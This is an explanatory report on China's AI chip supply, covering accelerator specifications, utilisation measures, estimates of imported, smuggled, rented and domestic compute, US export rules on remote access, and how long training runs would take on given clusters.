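# Scarce and idle AI chips in China: what laboratories can train and what state money can change

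## How AI chips become trained models, and what "idle" can mean

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. It comes from accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, which a developer buys or rents from a data centre. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced accelerators to China since 2022, and Chinese factories do not yet make enough to fill the gap. The number of chips a Chinese laboratory can buy or rent has therefore become one of the main limits on the models it can train.

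Reports about that limit seem to contradict each other. Laboratories describe a severe shortage. When Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Yet many of China's new data centres, a good part of them built with public money, are said to stand empty. TechRadar, relaying MIT Technology Review, repeated a claim from Chinese media that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle.

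The dates explain some of this, because the 80% figure describes centres from the building boom of 2023 and 2024, and Lau was speaking about two years later. But TrendForce's *China's AI Compute Dilemma* (2025), drawing on a Forbes story at third hand, reported both a shortage and idle chips in March 2025. According to the report, DeepSeek said its computing resources were limited, while advanced Nvidia chips sat unused elsewhere in the country. A shortage and a glut can exist together if the idle chips are unsuitable for training, or if "idle" doesn't mean what a reader would assume.

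### The companies and public bodies involved

Four start-ups come up repeatedly. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and publishes its models openly. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. MiniMax develops both models and consumer apps.

The large internet companies train models too, and have far more money. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Tencent makes Hunyuan and Baidu makes Ernie. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and its subsidiary T-Head designs chips. Anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* say that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is developing its own chips while buying from Huawei and Cambricon, and that Tencent buys more domestic chips from Huawei than from anyone else.

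Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's. Cambricon designs a competing line. SMIC manufactures most of Huawei's chips. CXMT makes memory chips and is trying to produce the fast kind that accelerators need.

Local governments commission many of the public computing centres, meaning AI data centres that a government body or state-owned firm has built or bought. Chinese documents call most of them intelligent computing centres (智算中心). Hanso (2025) counts 60 for 2023, and Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* describes more than 30 cities developing such sites. The state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run data centres, the networks between them, and platforms that offer customers other owners' spare compute.

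### What an accelerator does

An accelerator performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and a chip's peak speed is the most FLOP it can perform per second. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit that expresses a mixed stock of accelerators as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed.

Speed is of little use unless data arrives fast enough. A model consists of billions of stored numbers, its parameters, and the chip has to fetch them from memory before it can calculate with them. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A third figure, the speed of the links between chips, matters whenever a job is too big for one of them. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, compiled all three:

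| Accelerator | Year | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Link to other chips (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | 1,600 | 392 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 3,200 | 540 |

An Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 H100e by peak speed, but it reached only about 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's testing, which Blablová and Rahman cite. Totals in H100e therefore probably overstate the computing power of a stock with many Chinese chips.

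### Why training needs a cluster and inference does not

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The computer takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token, measures the error and adjusts all the parameters slightly. It repeats this step many thousands of times with new text.

A large model and the working data for training it do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide the model among a group of chips. They then run many copies of the group in parallel, each on a different slice of the batch of training data. During every step, the chips in a group pass intermediate results to one another, and at the end of the step all the groups combine their corrections to the model. Usually no chip can start the next step until every chip has finished, so one slow chip or link can hold up thousands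 of others. Developers therefore want identical chips on a single fast network, and ten sites with a thousand chips each are a poor substitute for one site with ten thousand. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), from a research institute under China's industry ministry, puts the threshold for a "super-large" cluster at ten thousand processors joined by a high-speed network.

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries, each with computing power equivalent to 2 million H100 chips. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest concentrated in a handful of data centres. The other has about 7 million, nearly all of them older or weaker, and its few advanced chips are spread across several clusters. ChinaTalk argues that only the first country could train the next generation of leading models. The numbers are invented, so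 they aren't evidence for this, but jobs that need more chips do spend more of their time moving data between them.

The link speed needed depends on the model, and the case against weaker chips is less clear-cut here than ChinaTalk makes it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates the speed needed for one heavy kind of traffic, in which tokens are sent between chips that hold different parts of the model. If the calculation takes at least as long as the transfer, the two can overlap and the transfer adds almost no time. For DeepSeek's largest model, 1 GB per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second of calculation. An Ascend 910C at full 16-bit speed would then need roughly 122 GB per second. Its links carry 540 GB per second, which is ample, but an ordinary PCIe 4.0 connection carries only 64. The estimate doesn't cover the traffic from pooling corrections across a whole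 cluster, and the speed-ups that DeepSeek's engineers report from overlapping, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, are for inference.

Inference means running a finished model, either to answer users or to produce data for further training. Each copy of the model needs only enough chips to hold it. Copies do not have to wait for each other, so a data centre could add a server of a different make in another city without slowing the first. The hardware can be modest. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (September 2026) describes a single server with four AMD MI250 accelerators, a design several years old, running a DeepSeek model of 284 billion parameters. The server produced about 1,300 tokens per second while handling 64 requests at once.

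Post-training, which sits between the two, covers the later stages that shape a pre-trained model, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, which is inference, and the developer then updates its parameters based on how good those answers were. Some of this work can run on chips that are unsuitable for pre-training.

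Chinese companies have divided their chips between training and inference for years. In November 2023 Lau told analysts that Tencent would try to move inference to weaker chips and keep its best ones for training (BusinessLIVE, *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local*, 2023). In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman wrote that many Chinese laboratories used Huawei's chips for inference and Nvidia's for large training runs.

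### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

A simple rule gives the size of a training run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*MoRE* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model, using 2 FLOP per parameter to carry the error back to earlier layers and 2 more to find how the parameter should change.

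"Active" matters because most large Chinese models are now mixtures of experts. Such a model has many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them, so the rest do no computation for that token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compared the rule with a fuller count of the operations in models of this type. The ratio between the two stayed close to one however few parameters were active, and it came closer as the models grew. The test used passages of 2,048 tokens. The rule undercounts for much longer passages because it ignores the computation needed to compare tokens with one another.

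DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek says it was pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Its pre-training compute was therefore about 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would wrongly give a figure 33 times as high. The estimate is a lower bound on the compute used to develop the model, since it omits post-training, trial runs and failed attempts.

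### Four things that reports call utilisation

Data centres have long sold space in racks, the cabinets that hold servers, and an owner can report the share of racks filled. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) distinguishes this business, which charges by cabinet, floor space and bandwidth, from services that charge for computing, for instance by the card-hour. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that the official plan for 2021 to 2023 also used racks, aiming for 20% more each year. A rack counts as full whether it holds accelerators or ordinary servers, even if they are switched off.

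The share of chips rented out is a different measure, though its name often suggests activity. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (Geyl, 2025), the reporting standard for Xiamen's compute platform, defines the "GPU usage rate" as the share of graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual name for Nvidia-style accelerators) allocated to customers. A centre that has rented out half its capacity reports 50%, even if its customers run nothing. The standard also includes hourly readings of each customer's actual use, but under a separate heading. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* likewise gives a figure of 77.7% of available hours for the university's own cluster, and warns that the scheduling software records only that a job had a chip, not whether the chip was busy.

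Between July and September 2026, 60% of Boston University's GPU capacity was reserved, but users used only 54% of the hours they had reserved (Boston University, 2026). About 32% of the total capacity was therefore in use. This measure, the share of all installed chips in use at a given time, is called fleet utilisation. It equals the share of chips rented (here, reserved) multiplied by the share of rented time in use.

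A chip that looks busy may be doing little useful work. SemiAnalysis' *GPU utilization* explains that ordinary monitoring software shows a chip as busy whenever a program is running on it, even if the program uses only a small part of the processor. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU), a stricter measure, is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful model calculations during training. Google Research introduced it in 2022, according to Uptime Institute (2025). Charles (2026), in *论文专题讲解:GPU Utilization*, retells a case from Trainy, a company that sells GPU-management software, in which the monitor read 100% while MFU was about 20%. According to Trainy, rewriting the inefficient parts of the program and dividing the model differently made training four times as fast.

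Nobody gets near 100% MFU. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which the H100 reached only 70 to 75% of its peak on pure matrix multiplication, the task it suits best. For whole training runs, Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) puts well-optimised models at 35 to 45%, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites cases below 10%.

A widely quoted Chinese figure, the "less than 5%" in The Star's *Tech war* (2024), refers to central processors, the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers, on machines that companies own privately. It does not measure how many AI chips are idle.

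To see how much the choice of measure matters, imagine a public centre with rack space for 10,000 accelerators, whose tenants all train models:

| Measure | Result | Chips left at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | 80% | 8,000 installed |
| Installed chips rented | 50% | 4,000 rented |
| Rented time in use | 60% | 2,400 busy on average |
| MFU | 35% | work equal to 840 chips at peak speed |
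| All four multiplied | 8.4% | 840 out of 10,000 |

The owner can truthfully announce 80% utilisation. The same centre reports 50% under Xiamen's definition, its fleet utilisation is 30%, and a critic who multiplies every underlying factor together gets 8.4%.

That last figure overstates the waste, because even a good operator would score well below 100%. A laboratory that filled every rack, allocated every chip and matched Uptime Institute's averages, with servers running 80% of the time at about 40% MFU, would score 32%. The imaginary centre delivers about a twelfth of its theoretical maximum, which is roughly a quarter of what a good operator could get from the same building.

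A laboratory short of chips could not simply take over the missing 91.6%. The 2,000 empty places hold no chips. Another 1,600 chips are idle at an average moment, but they are rented to tenants who will want them back. Low MFU comes from software and networks, so changing the tenant does not fix it by itself. The owner could offer the 4,000 unrented chips tomorrow. They would make a useful training cluster if they are Ascend 910Cs on one fast network, but a mixture of older cards bought in several batches may be good for little except inference.

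## Estimating how much compute Chinese developers can reach

A Chinese developer can legally import advanced foreign accelerators, buy smuggled ones, rent foreign ones in a data centre abroad, or buy advanced Chinese-made ones. The evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others. Outsiders can work out roughly what Nvidia and AMD sold to China from the companies' published accounts, but one estimate of smuggling in 2024 ranges from 17,500 to 780,000 chips.

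Most national totals are in H100 equivalents (H100e), calculated from peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses this method. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit speeds rarely changes a conversion much, because it roughly doubles the speed of both the H100 and the chip being compared with it.

### Legal imports, and the H200s in Hong Kong

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American export rules. It introduced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips.

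Nvidia redesigned its products after each round. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count from April 2026, follows the sequence. The 2022 rule set limits on a chip's calculation speed and on the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the A100 and H100 but have slower links. The 2023 rule stopped those too. Nvidia then offered the H20, with about 15% of the calculation speed of an H200 but very fast memory, and sold it until April 2025. ChinaTalk's estimates of what China bought, which rest on Epoch AI's data, come to nearly two million cards:

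| Chip | Period of legal sale | Cards | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | roughly as for the H20 | 32,500 | 22,000 |
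| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for the total and is more confident in this total than in any other part of its count. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so China's share is a guess.

H20s make up almost half of the total, but measuring them in H100e is misleading. By peak speed, an H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for serving users because inference depends so heavily on memory. The chips useful for training are the A100s, A800s and H800s, which together amount to about 217,000 H100e. None of them were bought recently, but they are still usable, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

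In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese-made AI chips. A public computing centre under that order could not buy Nvidia's chips even if Washington allowed the sale.

Washington then allowed some sales. BIS previously presumed it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips, but since 15 January 2026 it has considered them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. The exporter has to certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the importer must also screen its own customers so that no company on an American blacklist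 can use the chips remotely.

Few of the H200s have reached mainland data centres. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report of 5 November 2026 carried by CNA, cites two people familiar with the matter who put the number of H200s stored in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Beijing had not approved large imports. One source told Reuters that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* names ByteDance and Tencent among the recipients and reports that most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

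ChinaTalk's method counts an H200 as one H100e, so the Hong Kong stock is larger than everything in the table above combined, and releasing all of it would more than double China's legally imported compute. A full release doesn't seem to be the plan, though. CNA cites a July report by The Information that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, which companies were to use for training while they moved inference to Chinese processors. Even so, 10,000 H200s would give a single company a serious training cluster, just large enough for CAICT to call it "super-large".

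Prices suggest that buyers want far more chips than they can get. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the American rules. These cards will add to the supply only when they arrive.

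### Smuggled chips

The United States requires a licence to export the H100, the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China. Chips that enter China without a licence are contraband, and no company reports selling them.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That figure is the median of a simulation with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumes that smugglers dealt mostly in H100s and H200s that year, because weaker chips would not have been worth the risk, so it counts each chip as one H100e. ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e.

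ChinaTalk gives two reasons for the higher figure: a smuggled B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, and Chinese firms needed a replacement once they could no longer buy H20s. The higher figure also fits a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in one quarter of 2025, with the B200 the most popular model.

The two medians add up to about 450,000 H100e, close to the legal total. That similarity means little because the estimates are so uncertain: for 2024 alone, the upper end of the range is 45 times the lower end. Both figures also stop at the end of 2025. Servers with Blackwell chips were on offer in China for more than 20 million yuan in autumn 2026, according to CNA, but the price could be that high whether the trade was growing or shrinking.

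### Chips rented abroad

For several years, Chinese developers could easily rent advanced chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to a gap in the October 2023 rule, which barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS did not say whether a chip in Malaysia that served a Chinese customer over the internet was "for" that customer. Its older advice, described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suggested it was not. BIS had told cloud companies that export controls did not cover supplying computing capacity, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

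BIS dealt with purchases by Chinese subsidiaries before it dealt with renting. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement also applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A laboratory therefore could not have a Singapore subsidiary buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them in somebody else's data centre.

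BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in force since 19 November, targets that arrangement. Its text uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following a recent executive order. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre in any country, including China, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent. The requirement also applies to an operator that bought its chips for other customers and later takes on Chinese ones. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

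The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold, as do about 330 B200s. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among networked sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

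A second part of the rule covers both smuggling and renting. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. Holland & Knight's 1 December summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

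It is hard to judge how much capacity the rule will remove. BIS will review applications case by case, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the agency has not stated what factors it will weigh. The rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. It exempts recommender systems for shops and social media, which could matter to a company like ByteDance that runs both recommenders and large language models. ChinaTalk's largest doubt is about enforcement, because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, while the Commerce Department, which has to apply it, has been accused of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion.

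BIS's legal authority to regulate remote access is also in doubt. WilmerHale notes that BIS had campaigned for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate it. The House of Representatives has passed such a bill, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). BIS now says that the 2023 rule had prohibited these rentals all along, a claim that National Law Review openly disbelieves. A provider might stop serving Chinese customers out of caution, or it might go to court.

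Chinese developers get a large amount of compute through remote access on every estimate. In April 2026, ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of China's compute to remote access, or at least 930,000 H100e out of 2.8 million. In November, using a new supply model, it lowered the share to about a fifth. Counting only compute suitable for training the most advanced models, the November article puts the rented part at a third, "the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips". If the 1.2 million refers to the rented chips alone, which is the natural reading, and rented chips are a fifth of the whole, then China's supply had reached at least 6 million H100e by November.

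The share rises for advanced training because rented chips come in bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an analysis that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published on X. He concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Those chips are barred from China, so the companies must have rented them or used smuggled ones. The analysis is one person's inference and gives no quantities.

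Renting and smuggling can also overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations, according to a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted by ETV Bharat. If chips counted as rented in Malaysia later moved to China, an estimate that adds rented and smuggled chips together could count them twice.

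### Chinese-made chips

The United States limits the supply of Chinese-designed chips by restricting the equipment that Chinese chipmakers can buy. Its November rule also narrows the ways foreign factories can make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. Beijing's procurement order, by contrast, supports domestic chipmakers by reserving state-funded data centres for their products. The supply is still small by Nvidia's standards, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to Chinese firms' lack of high-bandwidth memory.

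ChinaTalk's April total allows a rough estimate of the compute from Chinese-made chips. Subtracting about 460,000 H100e of legal imports and 450,000 of smuggled chips leaves 1.9 million for domestic and rented chips together. Rented chips were more than a third of the total, or at least 930,000, which leaves at most about 950,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. This remainder could be well off because medians from separate simulations don't add up exactly. It also includes all the uncertainty in the smuggling figure.

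It also overstates the performance of domestic chips, which are slower in practice than their peak speed suggests. If DeepSeek's test result for the Ascend 910C held for the whole domestic stock, a nominal 950,000 H100e would perform like 750,000.

### Checking the supply count against demand

ChinaTalk's four channels together give about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That would be about 14% of the leading chip designers' cumulative output, which ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts at 20 million. A colleague then made a separate estimate from demand, without seeing this result. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates how much computing China's AI services and laboratories do, calculates how many chips they would need, and also arrives at 2.8 million.

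ChinaTalk starts with inference, and estimates that chatbots, business customers, video generation, surveillance and recommendation systems together need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these, while the hundreds of millions of people who ask a chatbot an occasional short question need only about 1,000. The least certain estimates are 30,000 for recommendation systems and 45,000 for a mixed group of government surveillance, military and industrial uses. Together they make up almost a third of the inference total, and the author is least confident in the second.

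Inference chips are not busy all the time, because demand varies over the day. ChinaTalk assumes that they work at 55% of capacity, so the number installed has to be higher:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

Training needs a different method, since a cluster may run flat out for weeks and then stop. ChinaTalk starts from the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and multiplies by 1.5, on the belief that Chinese laboratories understate their compute. It then assumes several large runs a year at each of five big companies, smaller programmes at ten other laboratories and five state or military bodies, and allowances for experiments, failures, and image and video models. The result is 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 70 times the adjusted figure for V3. If a training chip is available for four months of the year and works 80% of that time, it provides about 2,336 hours.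 Dividing one by the other gives 128,000 H100e, and the two pools together come to:

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 559,000 H100e

This is only a fifth of 2.8 million. The rest comes from one last division. ChinaTalk assumes that 20% of China's whole fleet is operating at any moment, the remainder being in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online:

559,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 20% rests on conversations and on the figures that other people commonly use, and ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. It also allows 40% to 70% for the inference chips. Repeating the sum with those values gives the following totals, in millions of H100e:

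| Share of the fleet operating | Inference chips 40% busy | Inference chips 55% busy | Inference chips 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

With the middle value for inference, the demand count is 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. It could therefore have matched almost any supply count between 1.6 and 7.2 million, so the close match is weak confirmation. The author concedes that both articles could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

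ChinaTalk's last step also treats idle chips as operating. It describes the 20% as the share of the installed fleet operating at a given moment, but its 559,000 H100e include extra inference chips to allow for quiet hours and a training pool that is idle for eight months of the year. On average, 237,000 H100e are running inference and 34,000 are training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year), a total of 271,000. If that is 20% of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's estimate.

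The 2.8 million total could still be right if the 20% is the share of chips that are deployed at all, busy or not. Fleet utilisation would then be 271,000 out of 2.8 million, or just under 10%. So either the total is too high or the share of chips at work is only about half of the 20% that ChinaTalk assumes. The supply count is the better guide, even with its wide range, because it does not depend on this calculation.

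### The Institute for Progress totals

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, has published much higher figures. It estimates the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and forecasts 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. These totals cover the same four channels as ChinaTalk's and include compute rented abroad, which accounts for 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2027. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is its total for all four channels, not just rentals.

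| Estimate, in millions of H100e | Total | Rented abroad | Located in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 | more than 0.93 | less than 1.87 |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Institute for Progress, 2027 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

The dates account for part of the difference. The institute expects the total to almost double in a year. If the total also grew at that pace during 2026, ChinaTalk's 2.8 million in April would become about 4.3 million by December. The institute's figure for 2026 also falls near the top of ChinaTalk's range.

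The two estimates of rented compute are nearly the same, so the gap is in chips located in China, where the institute's estimate is about twice ChinaTalk's. Growth does not explain why the difference is concentrated there. This category includes smuggled and domestic chips, for which the evidence is poorest. It would also include any H200s that had arrived or that a forecaster expected to arrive, which ChinaTalk left out because the orders were unconfirmed.

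Chinese statistics provide a loose, independent check on estimates of the chips in the country. Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a second-hand account in Bulgarian, puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflops (an exaflop is a million trillion operations per second) at the end of September 2026. The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast almost the same capacity for 2026, 2,576.5 exaflops, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Converting these figures to H100e depends on the number format, which neither report specifies. At 16 bits, 2,592 exaflops equals 2.6 million H100e, midway between the two think-tank figures for chips in China. At 8 bits, it equals only 1.3 million, below both figures.

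The institute made its forecast before the November rule, which directly affects rented chips, the fastest-growing part of the forecast. Rented chips make up 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that the institute expected China to add in 2027. If BIS's licensing froze renting at the 2026 level, China's total for 2027 would be 7 million H100e. If renting ended, the total would be 6 million, still more than in 2026. Both totals are probably too low, because they don't allow for Chinese companies replacing the lost capacity with H200s from Hong Kong or rentals that escape the rule. But the loss in quality may be greater than the totals show, since the rented chips are newer and sit in larger clusters.

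### One site from above

National totals give little information about the largest cluster a developer could use for one training run, so it helps to look at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100e in August 2026.

Epoch works mainly from satellite images. AI servers give off a lot of heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the machines inside can draw. At Horinger, two of the three zones have the cooling that AI work needs, and Epoch leaves out the third. It then converts power into computing capacity using company disclosures and what it knows about the available chips, here the Ascend 910B and 910C. It also reduces each building's capacity to about 76%, the reported share of racks filled in the surrounding development zone.

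Epoch decides when a building has started operating by looking for signs of activity, such as the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in some satellite images or the vapour that running cooling towers can give off. In March 2026, the building Epoch numbers 4 had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch did not count it. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. The site's capacity rose from 19,000 H100e in one building to 41,000 in two, then to 81,000 in August when a third opened. For one more building, Epoch had a local government notice of completion from September and allowed another three months for installing servers.

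These checks are good evidence that the buildings exist and have power, but weaker evidence of what is inside. The chip models are inferred, the 76% figure covers a whole zone, and a turning fan does not show whether a customer is using the chips or only paying for them. In the previous section's terms, Epoch has estimated installed chips.

Even so, the site helps show how concentrated China's AI chips are. Its 81,000 H100e are about 3% of ChinaTalk's April total and 2% of the chips that the Institute for Progress places in China. They are spread over three buildings in two zones, and the largest building holds about 40,000. Horinger may not be the biggest site in the country. Global Times reports that Envision opened a campus in August 2026 at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which the company describes as China's largest. Its planned capacity is 2 gigawatts, compared with Horinger's present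 170 megawatts. The rest of the stock is scattered among smaller sites. Pogled.info counts 52 Chinese centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

American sites reached Horinger's size two years earlier. Epoch AI lists a Google data centre at Papillion, with 80,000 H100e, as the world's largest in August 2024, and a site that Amazon built for Anthropic, with 300,000, as the largest in June 2025. The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached 1.2 million H100e in August 2026, and Horinger would have been about 7% as large. Epoch expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028, when a building with room for 100,000 of Huawei's next-generation Ascend 950 chips is due to open.

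## Working out what a given number of chips can train

A stock of chips sets no fixed limit on the size of a model, because a small cluster can do the same work as a large one if it runs for longer. The practical limit is how long a laboratory is willing to wait. A short formula gives the duration of a training run:

duration in seconds = training compute in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × MFU × share of time making progress)

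MFU covers only the time when training is running, so the last factor accounts for the hours the cluster spends stopped, restarting, or repeating work lost in a failure.

Take the 10,000 H200s that several big Chinese internet companies each received in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Suppose one of these companies wants to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), reaches 40% MFU and makes progress 80% of the time:

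9.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 3.0 million seconds ≈ 34 days

Halving any of the four factors doubles the time. With Huawei's chips, several of them are usually lower, so a developer has to make up the difference with more chips.

### What lowers each factor on Huawei's chips

Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles a chip's peak speed and halves the memory needed, with some loss of precision. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format, according to an outside analysis, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). Huawei's older chips cannot calculate in FP8. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B* and *昇腾 910C* list 16-bit peaks of 320 trillion FLOP per second for the Ascend 910B and 800 trillion for the 910C. Both figures are the manufacturer's claims and differ a little from the speeds in Blablová and Rahman's table. DeepSeek has run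 finished models on the 910C by converting them to 8-bit whole numbers, but whole numbers are poorly suited to training because the corrections to the model can be extremely small.

The newer Ascend 950DT supports FP8, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts its peak FP8 speed at about 1,034 trillion FLOP per second. If its 16-bit speed is half that, as is usual, the 950DT is slower at 16 bits than the 910C it replaces, and a developer would train faster on it only by using FP8.

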